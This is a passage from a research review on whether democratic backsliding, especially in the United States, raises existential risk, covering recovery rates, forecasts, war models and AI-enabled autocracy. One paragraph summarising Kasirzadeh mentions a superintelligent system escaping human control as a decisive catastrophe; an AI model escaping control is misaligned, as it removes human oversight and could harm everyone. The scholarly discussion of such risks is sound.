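The existing checks on a US president's power to order a nuclear strike depend on individual officials and officers. In Nixon's last days in office, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check any unusual order with him. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reminded senior officers that the launch procedure included him. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US nuclear forces, told the Senate in 2017 that officers could refuse an illegal order. Backsliding could weaken this safeguard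 if a president replaced independent commanders and lawyers with loyalists. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force.

The administration's supporters answer that an elected president is entitled to choose his commanders. They have a good point about the safeguard, because a general who blocks the president's order undermines civilian control of the armed forces, which is also a democratic principle. Kargil shows the opposite danger, that of weak civilian control. Pakistan's generals planned the operation, and the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, later said they had not fully informed him. They overthrew him in October 1999.

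There is little systematic evidence about how backsliding affects the checks on a president's military orders. There are only a few anecdotes, some of them disputed, and nobody has seen what officers do when a president insists on an order they consider illegal. If enemy missiles were in flight, a president would have only minutes to decide whether to launch, and even a healthy democracy could do little to check the decision.

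### Few great powers, few wars

Great powers have not fought a full-scale war against each other since the Korean War ended in 1953. If the risk of such a war were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 73 years would be about 48%. At 2% a year, it would be about 23%. The record is weak evidence for one rate over the other, so it can't establish how much of the risk depends on domestic institutions. Nuclear deterrence may also have prevented such a war regardless of the type of government.

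Only three of the ten pairs among the UN Security Council's five permanent members are pairs of democracies. Those three democracies, Britain, France and the United States, are also allies, so nobody can separate the effect of democracy on the peace between them from the effect of alliance. *Democratization and international conflict during and after the third wave* (2026) argues that the present decline will not undo the democratic peace everywhere. This seems most plausible for Western Europe, where countries have cooperated for decades.

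The most dangerous pairs of countries, the United States with Russia and with China, have never consisted of two established democracies, so there is no democratic peace for American backsliding to end. Backsliding could raise the risk of war only by changing how the United States behaves or how others respond to it. The evidence for such an effect is the increase in hostile acts that Appel and Croco found and the research on unrestrained autocrats. Both draw mostly on smaller states, many of which had no nuclear weapons to make their leaders cautious.

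Democratic decline elsewhere may have mattered more. If Russia had become an established democracy after 1991, the democratic peace might have applied to relations between the two countries with the largest nuclear arsenals. Whether or not Russia was ever a democracy, its voters could no longer remove their leader by the time it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

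## How often is backsliding reversed, and could AI make it permanent?

Democratic backsliding can raise the risk of other catastrophes while it lasts, but it can ruin the long-term future by itself only if nobody can undo it. Countries have often undone it, although how often depends heavily on what counts as a recovery. Some researchers think advanced AI could remove the pressures that made rulers give up power, in which case past recoveries would be a poor guide to the future.

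### Counting U-turns

The most complete count comes from V-Dem. In a working paper, *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) looked for cases since 1900 in which a country moved away from democracy and soon moved back. They later called these cases "U-turns". A country qualifies if

- its score on V-Dem's electoral index falls by at least 0.10,
- the score then rises by at least 0.10, and
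- the rise begins no more than five years after the fall ends.

The five-year limit is meant to ensure that the rise is a reaction to the fall. It gives most countries time for at least one election, but Nord and colleagues admit that it is arbitrary. Argentina's score fell from 0.52 to 0.10 after a coup in 1966 and was back at 0.57 by 1974, which counts as a U-turn although the recovery lasted two years. Soldiers seized power again in 1976 and left in 1983. The recovery that followed has lasted more than forty years, but it doesn't count because the gap between the fall and the rise was six years.

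By these rules, 98 of the 204 declines that had ended by 2022 (48%) became U-turns. The share was 42% up to 1994 and 70% afterwards (32 of 46). The 2025 version in the journal *Democratization* gives 52% overall and 73% since the mid-1990s. In that version, 90% of U-turns returned a country to roughly its earlier level of democracy or a higher one.

These percentages leave out 40 declines that were still under way at the end of 2022. On the working paper's figures, the share since the mid-1990s would fall to 37% if none of the 40 reversed and rise to 84% if all did. Nord and colleagues suggest that about 28 might reverse if the recent trend continues. That is probably optimistic, because quick declines are more likely to have ended already and may be easier to reverse.

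### Slow declines in democracies

The 73% figure covers every kind of regime. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) points out that 36 of the 68 cases since 1900 that returned to roughly their starting level began and ended as non-democracies. The record since 1900 also includes cases like the Netherlands, which regained its democracy after the German occupation. The Loop's *Why it matters how we talk about the 'global' autocratisation trend* warns that researchers lose touch with political realities when they turn such different histories into comparable "episodes".

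Declines that start in a democracy look worse. According to V-Dem's *U-turns*, a policy brief from January 2025, democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 such cases since 1994 with a known outcome. It returned through a U-turn in 54% of the breakdowns, or 42% of all declines that began in democracies. Kaufman (2025) gives a less alarming picture, with many more episodes of backsliding stopping short of breakdown. Part of the difference is that V-Dem counts only substantial declines, which leaves out countries where backsliding stops early.

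Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, set the strictest test. To separate gradual backsliding from coups, they included only declines that lasted at least five years and were no faster than a set limit. Of the 25 countries that met these criteria since 1990, only Guatemala, Poland, Czechia and Sri Lanka had regained their original score on the Liberal Democracy Index, and only Sri Lanka had kept it for more than five years.

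| Who counted | Which declines | What counts as recovery | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nord and colleagues | Finished declines in any regime since the mid-1990s | The score rises again by 0.10 | 73% |
| V-Dem's brief | Declines in democracies since 1994 | Democracy returns after breaking down | 42% |
| Somer and McCoy | Gradual declines in 25 countries since 1990 | The country regains its original score | 16% |
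| Somer and McCoy | The same 25 countries | It also keeps that score for over five years | 4% |

Recoveries also tend not to last. Bianchi and colleagues found that almost 90% of the countries that had returned to democracy since 1994 declined again within five years. The two exceptions, Mali and Malawi, stopped being democracies in the sixth year. Even Sri Lanka's recovery is doubtful. Its reforming president, Maithripala Sirisena, tried to install his authoritarian predecessor as prime minister in 2018, and the predecessor's brother won the presidency the next year.

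The 73% figure is therefore much too hopeful for a democracy that is slowly eroding under an elected leader. But the low figures at the bottom of the table do not show that backsliding is permanent. A country that swings between democracy and autocracy is governed badly, but it is not locked in, because its people can still change the regime.

Backsliding seems easier to reverse early. On average, successful reversals began about five years after the decline started. V-Dem's brief found no democracy that had returned to its earlier level after declining for more than a decade, with the possible exception of Bolivia.

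### What became of 35 hybrid regimes

*The New Competitive Authoritarianism* (Levitsky and Way, 2020) covers a longer period, following the 35 competitive authoritarian regimes of the early 1990s until 2019. Researchers chose these regimes before knowing how they would end.

| Path from 1990 to 2019 | Regimes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Became democracies and stayed so | 15 | Ghana, Slovakia, Taiwan |
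| Became democracies, then relapsed | 6 | Nicaragua, Senegal, Serbia |
| Stayed competitive authoritarian | 10 | Kenya, Tanzania, Zimbabwe |
| Became fully authoritarian | 4 | Belarus, Cambodia, Cameroon, Russia |

Only five of the 35 were fully authoritarian in 2019, including Nicaragua, which had relapsed. Some outcomes have changed since then. For example, Mexico was among the 15 democracies, but V-Dem now classes it as an electoral autocracy.

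In their 2010 book, Levitsky and Way found that regimes with close ties to the West democratised, while elsewhere the outcome depended on how well organised the state and the ruling party were. Western pressure had weakened by 2020, but most of these regimes still had not become full dictatorships. One reason was that many autocrats could not rely on their own security forces. In Kyrgyzstan in 2010, a few thousand lightly armed protesters overwhelmed the police and brought down the president. In Madagascar in 2002, the army refused to repress crowds after a stolen election, and the president fell. Better technology might make weak rulers like these less vulnerable.

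### Poland, Brazil and Hungary

Recent reversals in larger countries began with elections. In Poland, the Law and Justice party lost its majority in 2023 after eight years in government. Bianchi and colleagues describe how the party's appointees on the Constitutional Tribunal then obstructed the new prime minister, Donald Tusk, as did President Andrzej Duda, a party ally, with his veto. Duda's successor since 2025, Karol Nawrocki, also has the party's backing. Tusk's government can achieve little unless it breaks the rules, which would weaken the rule of law it promised to restore.

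In Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election, and some of his supporters attacked government buildings soon afterwards. During his presidency, the number of military personnel in senior posts had grown by 438. In January 2025, V-Dem's brief nonetheless named Brazil, Poland and the United States as recent examples of democracies that had avoided breakdown, just before the US score had its largest one-year fall on record.

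Zambia is a similar warning. The working paper on U-turns opened with it because voters had removed an increasingly authoritarian president in 2021. But by March 2026, V-Dem had moved the country back to electoral autocracy, according to Democracy Without Borders.

Hungary is the hardest test of the ten-year pattern because Fidesz had governed for 16 years. In 2020 Levitsky and Way wrote that Orbán's hold on power "appears secure", but in April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated him and won enough seats to change the constitution. A June amendment limited prime ministers to eight years in office and applies retroactively, which bars Orbán from returning, according to *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) by the Warsaw research institute OSW. By the end of November the government had also removed the president and forced out the head of the Constitutional Court, according to Global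 Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026).

*Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* (Hanson, 2026) found broad public support for this programme, but also analysts who feared a backlash. Supporters can argue that a court full of Orbán's appointees would block any attempt to repair Hungary's democracy, while Orbán's voters can object that a law written to exclude one politician takes a choice away from them. Hungary's opposition was able to win after 16 years of Orbán's rule, but the country has not yet recovered its earlier level of democracy.

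### Forecasts for the United States

Lintz (2025) collected forecasts about American democracy in *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible*, an October 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A follow-up, *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* (2026), checked the same questions on 5 March 2026. Most of the questions came from Metaculus, where forecasters compete for accuracy without betting, or from Manifold, where people bet play money.

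| Question | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will *The Economist* stop classing the US as a democracy before 2030? (Metaculus) | 25% | 17% |
| Will the US still be a liberal democracy when Trump's term ends? (Manifold) | 61% | 40% |
| Will Trump's second term be the end of democracy "as we know it"? (Manifold) | 48% | 23% |
| Will Trump seriously attempt a third term? (Manifold) | 15% | 18% |
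| Will Trump stay in power past 2028? (Metaculus) | 3% | 3% |
| Will there be a civil war before 2031? (Metaculus) | 4% | 3% |

Lintz offered the list to prompt thought, not as proof. A commenter who had once been Manifold's top trader called the Manifold figures very misleading, partly because market creators could decide subjectively whether "democracy is over". The trader proposed asking whether Trump would be president on 1 March 2029 without a constitutional amendment, and expected odds below 5%. Another commenter objected that a legal change can also end democracy, as Germany's Enabling Act did in 1933. Lintz also corrected a serious error in the post, which had first said that 70% of backsliding cases ended in full autocracy, when the U-turn study implied about 30%. Even 30% is imprecise, because some of the declines that were not U-turns stopped short of autocracy.

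Markets on distant events have a further problem, which is that money tied up in a bet earns no interest. Suppose a "no" contract pays $1 if an event does not happen within t years. A trader who gives the event probability p, and could earn interest r elsewhere, will buy the contract only if

price of "no" < (1 − p) / (1 + r)^t.

At 4% interest over four years, even a trader who is certain that an event won't happen should pay no more than 85.5 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it doesn't, so nobody profits from pushing the event's price below 14.5%. The follow-up cites a study by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen of 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former betting site. Prices were fairly accurate shortly before a market closed, but when it had more than 100 days to run they were biased by 5 to 11 percentage points, with unlikely events overpriced and likely ones underpriced. Polymarket, which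 uses real money, now pays 4% interest on some long political bets, which should remove most of this distortion. Its price implied a 2% chance that Trump would win the 2028 election.

The follow-up concluded that markets had missed America's democratic decline and that effective altruists should trust experts instead. A commenter found several errors in this argument. If markets overprice unlikely events, they overstate the chance of dictatorship. The problem of forgone interest does not apply to Metaculus, and Manifold long offered loans to offset it. The follow-up also gave the October price of the "end of democracy" question as 26%, but Lintz had recorded 48%, so the follow-up missed a large fall.

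Its comparison with experts has another flaw. The 14-point drop in Bright Line Watch's ratings was over by April 2025, six months before Lintz collected the first forecasts. The experts had predicted a further fall, to 48 in 2027, but their ratings have since partly recovered.

Some of these prices are now out of date. V-Dem has since downgraded the United States, so the "liberal democracy" question can resolve yes only if the country recovers. The Economist Intelligence Unit's score is further from its threshold. The unit classes countries scoring above 6 as democracies, and if the American score kept falling at its 2025 pace, it would take more than eight years to reach 6. The president's party has also lost both chambers of Congress in an election whose results it largely accepted. Together, this evidence makes a lasting loss of democratic quality much more likely than a dictatorship by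 2029.

### Is democracy a fad?

All of these forecasts end within a few years. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, looked a thousand years ahead in his 2021 essay "Is Democracy a Fad?" He guessed that if people and states still exist then, there is about an 80% chance that a much smaller share of people will live in proper democracies than today.

Part of the case that democracy could decline is an outside view, based on the general historical record rather than the details. States are about five thousand years old, and nearly all of them have been dictatorships. Democracy has been common for only about two hundred years, and trends of that length do reverse. Democracy in ancient Greece died out after a few centuries, and European witch-hunting rose and vanished within two. But Christianity, Islam and the state itself have spread for far longer without reversing.

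A simple rule gives a similar number. If people today are equally likely to be living at any point in a trend's lifetime, a trend that has lasted 200 years has a 200 / (200 + 1,000) chance of lasting another thousand, or one in six. The rule's weakness is that it uses no information about democracy. A commenter argued that Garfinkel's essay showed that two-century trends sometimes reverse but gave no figure for how often, and that "often" might mean 5% of a very large set. The commenter would have stayed closer to 50% until someone had built a database of historical trends. Garfinkel welcomed the idea but warned that historians may have overlooked many short-lived trends.

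The inside view comes from a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites concede democracy when they fear voters' policies less or fear revolt more. Industrialisation made elites less afraid of voters' policies because factories are harder to divide up than estates, and their owners can threaten to build elsewhere and profit when taxes pay to educate workers. It also made revolt more of a threat, because workers in cities could organise and strike, and governments needed them as soldiers.

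Garfinkel argued that full automation would reverse each of these changes. Once machines work better and more cheaply than people, a strike or a refusal to serve in the army would threaten nobody. If machines can also suppress protests, revolt would become much less dangerous to rulers. Elites would also have more to lose from democracy, because a large population living on welfare might demand radical redistribution, which would no longer disrupt production much. Garfinkel saw today's democracies as existing in a period between industrialisation and automation when conditions favour democracy.

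The strongest reason to doubt that AI could make backsliding permanent is Przeworski and Limongi's finding that democracy survives best where people are rich. If automation made output enormous, owners could give everyone a comfortable life at little cost to themselves, and would have less reason to fight over the rest. But abundance would not force them to share, and people with no bargaining power would depend on their goodwill.

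### Why democracies lasted

Acemoglu and Robinson mainly explain why elites first allowed democracy. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) also reviews research on why it survived, and concludes that democracies outperformed their rivals. One study found that income per head rises by about 20% after a country democratises. Democracies have also won more of their wars, perhaps because they choose them more carefully, and their leaders get better information.

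Von Knebel thinks advanced AI could also weaken these advantages. It could ease autocrats' difficulty in processing information, which has been one of their main handicaps, and automated forces would be less likely to stage a coup. AI could favour whoever deploys it with the fewest scruples. Von Knebel considers the automation of work and rising inequality the biggest threats, and automated armies and cheaper repression contributing factors.

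Unlike Garfinkel, von Knebel doubts that elites gave up power mainly because they feared revolt. Heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic, and Libyans, who owned 15.5 guns per 100 people, still needed NATO's help to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. This is a weak test, because crowds and strikers can threaten a government without guns. Von Knebel finds better support for the idea that rulers extended the vote because they needed willing soldiers and taxpayers for wars. On that account, the end of mass armies matters more than the policing of protests, and it might come before full automation.

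The paper reviews other people's research, and some of the links are disputed. For example, one study of 132 countries found that democracies innovate more, while others found no difference.

### Would past reversal rates still hold?

V-Dem's brief attributes most recent U-turns to some combination of independent courts, fair elections, united oppositions, mass protest and foreign pressure. Of these, only mass protest obviously depends on the power of crowds. Orbán lost power to Magyar through an election rather than a general strike, so it may seem that AI would not prevent this kind of reversal.

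But the threat of resistance can work without anyone carrying it out. A leader who loses an election may leave because refusing would bring strikes, protests and soldiers who disobey. If machines did the work and the policing, the same leader could ignore the result at less risk. Courts and elections would then protect democracy only as long as the people who controlled the machines chose to obey the rulings and results. Past reversal rates are therefore weak evidence about a fully automated state, and nobody has data on one.

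Past reversals remain a reasonable guide for now, because governments still depend on human officials, soldiers and taxpayers. The danger is greatest for a country that has already lost its checks on power by the time that dependence ends. Its rulers would need to stay in power only until then, and V-Dem's figures suggest that many can do so for a decade.

Even so, AI could make reversals harder without making them impossible. If half of all autocracies now fall within 20 years and the annual chance of falling stays constant, almost none would last a thousand years. If AI cut that chance tenfold, half would fall within about 200 years and about 3% would last a thousand. If it cut the chance a hundredfold, about 70% would last that long. Lock-in on the scale existential-risk researchers fear would therefore require AI to remove nearly every way an autocracy can end, including the ones Caplan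 worried about losing, such as doubters within the regime and the example of freer countries abroad.

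## By what routes could backsliding raise existential risk, and by how much?

Nobody has measured how much democratic backsliding changes the chance of an existential catastrophe. Researchers can only work out how a weaker democracy might make particular disasters more likely, look for evidence for each step, and roughly estimate the overall effect.

### Hazards and weaknesses

Most lists of existential risks name hazards, such as an engineered virus or a nuclear war. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, objected that a list like this leaves out the condition of the society that the hazard strikes. They adapted a formula from disaster research:

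existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in institutions, economy or culture that makes a society more likely to succumb, and exposure is the extent of contact between hazard and vulnerability. A major earthquake kills few people if the buildings are strong or if nobody lives nearby. If hazard and exposure stay the same, a 10% rise in vulnerability raises the risk by 10%. On this view, a government could make a new virus more dangerous to humanity without having helped create it.

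Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities partly by how people came to have them. Some are part of being human, such as the need for food and air. Others arise because people fail to act, act carelessly or choose to be vulnerable. Their example of a deliberate vulnerability is American nuclear policy, which gives very few people the authority to launch and relies on fallible warning systems in order to keep the threat of retaliation believable. Their examples of careless ones include public distrust of the authorities, which can weaken the response to a disaster. The "boring apocalypses" of the paper's title are slow declines in which a fairly small shock finally destroys a fragile society.

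The formula helps organise the problem but can't produce an estimate, because vulnerability has no agreed unit. Liu and colleagues also accept that vulnerability doesn't matter for the most extreme hazards. For example, the quality of government would make no difference if a physics experiment destroyed the Earth.

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a similar complaint and stressed that responses to a threat can also be dangerous. Governments facing an emergency often claim special powers and then keep them. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. Governments may also reach for such powers when a response is already going badly, so the powers may not have caused the deaths. Nuclear weapons provide a clearer example. Fear of a sudden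 Soviet attack led the United States to give one person the power to order a launch and to expand official secrecy, at a time when its elections and courts worked normally. The influence therefore runs in both directions, since fear of catastrophe can weaken democracy.

They also argue that democracy itself lowers risk, because voters are unlikely to accept a danger that could kill them and because diverse groups solve problems better than uniform groups whose members are individually more accurate. But voters can only refuse dangers they know about, and an elected cabinet may be no more diverse than a ruling party's central committee.

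Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies similar reasoning to AI. On the "decisive" hypothesis, one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system escaping human control, kills everyone or ruins the future. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, attackers use hacked household devices against power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Citizens resist government surveillance, and governments respond by increasing it, which further weakens democratic institutions.

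Kasirzadeh puts no probability on this scenario and leaves open how much damage a society can absorb before it collapses. Societies also repair themselves, as West Germany and Japan did in becoming rich democracies within a few decades of 1945. The accumulative hypothesis holds only if harms build up faster than people can undo them. Backsliding makes that more plausible when it removes the courts, journalists and opposition parties that push governments to fix their mistakes.

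### War and nuclear weapons

Backsliding governments commit about 50% more hostile acts towards other countries, according to Appel and Croco, but most of those acts are verbal. They might still raise existential risk by increasing tension, even if the leader doesn't want a war. Stephen Clare's 80,000 Hours profile, *Great power conflict*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly during the Cold War, but the number of nuclear warheads in the world rose from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986. Officials were also more likely to read a false alarm as a real attack when tension was high.

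Clare also uses the economist Chris Blattman's list of reasons for war. One is "unchecked interests", where a leader stands to gain from a war and the people harmed by it can't hold the leader to account. Backsliding makes this worse almost by definition. It is less directly connected to other reasons on the list, such as uncertainty and misperception, which also affect leaders who answer to voters.

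Backsliding could also lead to civil conflict. *Destabilization of the United States* (2024), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a failed seizure of power that turns into civil conflict in a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. It cites the political scientist Barbara Walter, who reports that countries between democracy and autocracy whose politics divide along ethnic lines have a 4% chance of civil conflict each year. That comes to about one in three over ten years. The essay also gives a reason to doubt that the figure fits the United States, which is that countries in that middle group may be prone to conflict mainly because their governments are weak. The nearest precedent is fairly reassuring, although it was mostly peaceful. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and all of them had gone to Russia by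 the end of 1996.

### Cooperation between countries

No country can protect itself alone from a pandemic or another state's weapons laboratory. Backsliding might make international agreements harder to reach because other governments will doubt a promise that one leader can cancel at will.

On the first day of his second term, Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. His supporters argue that the WHO mishandled Covid-19 and that both cost Americans too much. Trump did not need to weaken any court or legislature to give these orders, so they are better evidence about populist shocks, and about how much American policy can change after an ordinary election, than about backsliding.

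Clare's examples of failed cooperation involve both autocracies and a democracy. In 2022, Russian diplomats reportedly hampered work to strengthen the treaty against biological weapons, and China left climate talks in protest at American policy towards Taiwan. But the United States, then a liberal democracy on V-Dem's index, had reportedly joined Russia in blocking a strong treaty on autonomous weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how a race for AI between rival powers could discourage safety precautions and take money and attention from other dangers. Such a race can happen even between well-governed countries.

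### Health agencies and competent government

The best long-run evidence on how well populists govern is economic. In *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023) identified 51 populist presidents and prime ministers between 1900 and 2020, out of about 1,500 leaders in 60 countries (the total is from their shorter 2024 version). After 15 years, income per head was 10% lower than they estimated it would have been under a non-populist leader, equivalent to about 0.7 percentage points less growth each year. Populist rule also tended to bring economic isolation, instability and weaker institutions.

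Voters often turn to populists in a crisis, so some of these countries might have done badly anyway. The result depends on how well the economists' estimate allows for this. An average also doesn't show who gained, such as poor Ecuadorians under Correa. Even so, this is better evidence of harm than the Covid-19 comparisons, because it covers far more governments over a much longer period.

A 10% loss of income is not a threat to humanity, but it matters because a smaller economy pays for less research and fewer hospitals, and because a government that manages its economy badly may also manage an epidemic badly. The second link is a guess, although it fits the higher excess mortality under populists in 2020.

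In June 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines. He said that the committee had conflicts of interest and that replacing all its members would restore public trust. Many doctors' organisations thought the dismissals would reduce it. Backsliding matters here mostly because it lets mistakes last longer. A health secretary in a healthy democracy could also dismiss advisers, but Congress would be more likely to hold hearings that could force a change of course.

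### Control of dangerous technology

To regulate laboratories, a government needs inspectors who can report bad news, and secrecy makes this harder. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 but kept developing them. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat and did not admit the truth until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. If the agent had been a virus that spreads between people, years of denial could have done far more harm.

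Regulators also need to be able to stand up to companies. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how, in 2021, Facebook restricted news in Australia and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine over a proposed law that would make them pay for journalism. The government and the companies settled. A government that depends on a few friendly firms for money or favourable coverage would find it harder to regulate them. If it used regulation to punish critics, every company would have a reason to hide its problems.

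### An opening for lasting autocracy

A lasting autocracy could be an existential catastrophe if it spread widely enough, and war could help it spread. In a 2022 model of great-power war, Clare guessed that such a war has a 1% chance of ending in a global totalitarian takeover, and that the takeover has a 1% chance of being permanent. This gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that the war leads to permanent totalitarianism. Clare later estimated a 0.3% chance of stable totalitarianism by any route over the next century, which is about 30 times higher because a regime with advanced AI might not need to win a world war first.

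Armies are an important obstacle to domestic takeovers. *Destabilization of the United States* argues that American forces are well placed to stop an open seizure of power but not a legal one. If the Supreme Court upheld a disputed transfer of power, generals who intervened would be breaking the law. The military safeguard therefore depends partly on independent courts.

### Why the effect could run the other way

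Democracies protect free inquiry, and free inquiry can spread dangerous knowledge. By 2011, two teams, one in the Netherlands and one led by a researcher in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked for key details to be left out, then changed its mind, and journals published both studies in 2012. The US government paused funding for such experiments only in 2014 and lifted the pause three years later.

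*Civilizational vulnerabilities* summarises Bostrom's general argument for this worry. If someone invented a technology with which a small group could kill 15% of humanity, governments today couldn't watch everyone closely enough to stop such a group. The limits that liberal democracies place on surveillance could then be fatal, and a state with fewer limits might be safer.

Cremer and Kemp reply that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They add that armed forces, powerful states and large technology companies create most of these hazards and would also run the surveillance. The 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk supports their point about armed forces and states. An autocracy can ban a technology quickly, but it can also pursue one in secret. China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui in 2019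 for creating gene-edited babies, but its regulators had failed to stop him. Democracies can impose limits too, and Cremer and Kemp credit a 1976 treaty with curbing research on weather weapons.

Variety among governments may also be useful. Clare points out that Covid-19 could have been worse if every country had followed a policy like the American one, and Liu and colleagues list the growing uniformity of practices and ideas as a global vulnerability. This is a good argument against a single world policy but a weak one in favor of backsliding, because autocracies already outnumber democracies and turning more democracies into autocracies would reduce variety.

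Slower growth under populists could even lower existential risk if it delayed dangerous inventions. That would depend on which country slowed down, since a rival might make the same inventions first.

### Clare's model of great-power war

No one has built a numerical model of backsliding as an existential risk factor, but Clare's model of great-power war shows how one might work. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022), published on the Effective Altruism Forum, Clare estimated about a 35% chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers (the United States, China, India and Russia) by 2100, a 10% chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War, and a 1% to 2% chance of an existential disaster caused by great-power war.

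Clare reached the last figure by splitting the risk into chains of events and estimating each step. A nuclear war, for example, threatens humanity's survival mainly if its smoke blocks enough sunlight to ruin harvests, and Clare put the chance that a large exchange would do this severely at perhaps 5%. More than 99% of the total came from weapons not yet invented. Clare gave ranges for each step in that chain, and the table adds one illustrative value from each range.

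| Step | Clare's range if there is a war | Value used | Clare's range if there is no war | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone invents weapons that transform warfare | Over 50% | 60% | Over 50% | 60% |
| Someone deploys them | 30–70% | 50% | 5–30% | 15% |
| Their use causes an existential catastrophe | 0.5–25% | 7% | 0.1–15% | 4% |
| All three happen | | 2.1% | | 0.36% |

With a 35% chance of war, the total is 0.35 × 2.1% + 0.65 × 0.36%, or about 1%, at the bottom of Clare's range. On these values, a great-power war raises existential risk by about 1.7 percentage points, from 0.36% to 2.1%.

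If backsliding raised the chance of a great-power war from 35% to 40%, it would add 0.05 × 1.74, or just under 0.09 percentage points, to existential risk. If the 50% rise in hostile acts carried over fully to wars between great powers, the chance of war would rise to 52.5%, adding about 0.3 points. The second estimate is probably far too high, since hostile words are much more common than wars.

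Clare warned that more research could change some of the inputs tenfold. Several academics Clare consulted disliked the model because it ignores feedback, such as new weapons making countries more hostile. It also leaves out the effects of tension short of war, which Clare thought were too uncertain to estimate. Backsliding probably matters most through these effects. Clare later widened the estimate of existential risk from war to between 0.05% and 2%, and said in a forum post about *Great power conflict* that the earlier work had probably overestimated the chance of a war that kills everyone.

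### An illustrative calculation

The same method can cover all the routes at once. Suppose that there is a 20% chance of a lasting autocracy in the United States this century, and that it would raise total existential risk from 10% to 12%. These numbers are invented to show how the calculation works. The contribution is

0.20 × (12% − 10%) = 0.4 percentage points.

This is about a quarter of the risk Ord attributes to great-power war, though the two overlap because some of the extra risk from autocracy would come through war. A lasting autocracy would have to raise existential risk from 10% to 15% to contribute a full percentage point.

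| Chance of lasting US autocracy | Adds 0.5 points of risk | Adds 2 points | Adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The bottom row uses the figure from *Destabilization of the United States*, which predicted a 60% chance of authoritarian rule or civil conflict within ten years and considered any estimate below 15% unreasonable. Those figures date from 2022 and include civil conflict and short-lived authoritarian regimes. The 2026 midterms make 60% look much too high. Even 20% is probably too high for an autocracy that lasts for decades, given how often countries recover.

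The same calculation can include the opposing arguments. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that autocracy would add two percentage points of risk, and a 40% chance that it would remove one, should expect it to add 0.8 points. Multiplying that by the 20% chance of autocracy gives 0.16 points. Cremer and Kemp would distrust all these figures, because numbers can make guesses look scientific, but the calculation still helps identify which guess affects the result most.

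War alone can't account for the two extra points in the example. Even if a lasting American autocracy raised the chance of a great-power war from 35% to 100%, that would add only about 1.1 points on the values used above. Most of a two-point rise would have to come from elsewhere. The obvious candidate is AI, which Ord considers the largest single existential risk, with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe over the coming century. If an autocratic United States handled AI badly enough to raise that risk by a fifth, that would add the full two points. But the autocracy would have to be in power when the most dangerous systems arrived, and we have no past case to help us judge whether it would manage them worse than a democracy.

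## Should effective altruists work on protecting democracy?

Even if backsliding adds to existential risk, it does not follow that effective altruists should work on it. Their usual way of comparing causes can be written as a product:

good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

Scale is the good done by solving 1% of a problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in spending would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in spending that one extra dollar represents. For example, $1 million adds 1% to a field that spends $100 million a year, but only 0.05% to a field that spends $2 billion. If the two problems are equally tractable, the one with more funding must be 20 times as large in scale for the extra money to do as much good. Few people in the debate deny that democracy is important, so they argue mostly about whether it is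 important enough to outweigh the amount already spent on it.

### The proposals

Bryan Schonfeld made an early case for promoting democracy in *Democracy Promotion as an EA Cause Area* (2020). Schonfeld cited benefits to peace and public health, and stressed the economic growth that tends to follow democratisation. Political institutions also tend to last for centuries, so a small improvement in a new democracy might still do good long after its donors have died. Schonfeld focused mainly on fragile democracies abroad and discussed the United States mostly as a source of funds.

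One reader added that nobody can be sure which moral views are right, and that it would be disastrous if humanity permanently adopted the wrong ones. The reader argued that free speech makes mistakes easier to discover and that a variety of opinions makes lock-in harder. Another reader doubted the evidence that democracy promotes peace, because the United States had helped to topple elected governments in Iran, Guatemala, Brazil and Chile.

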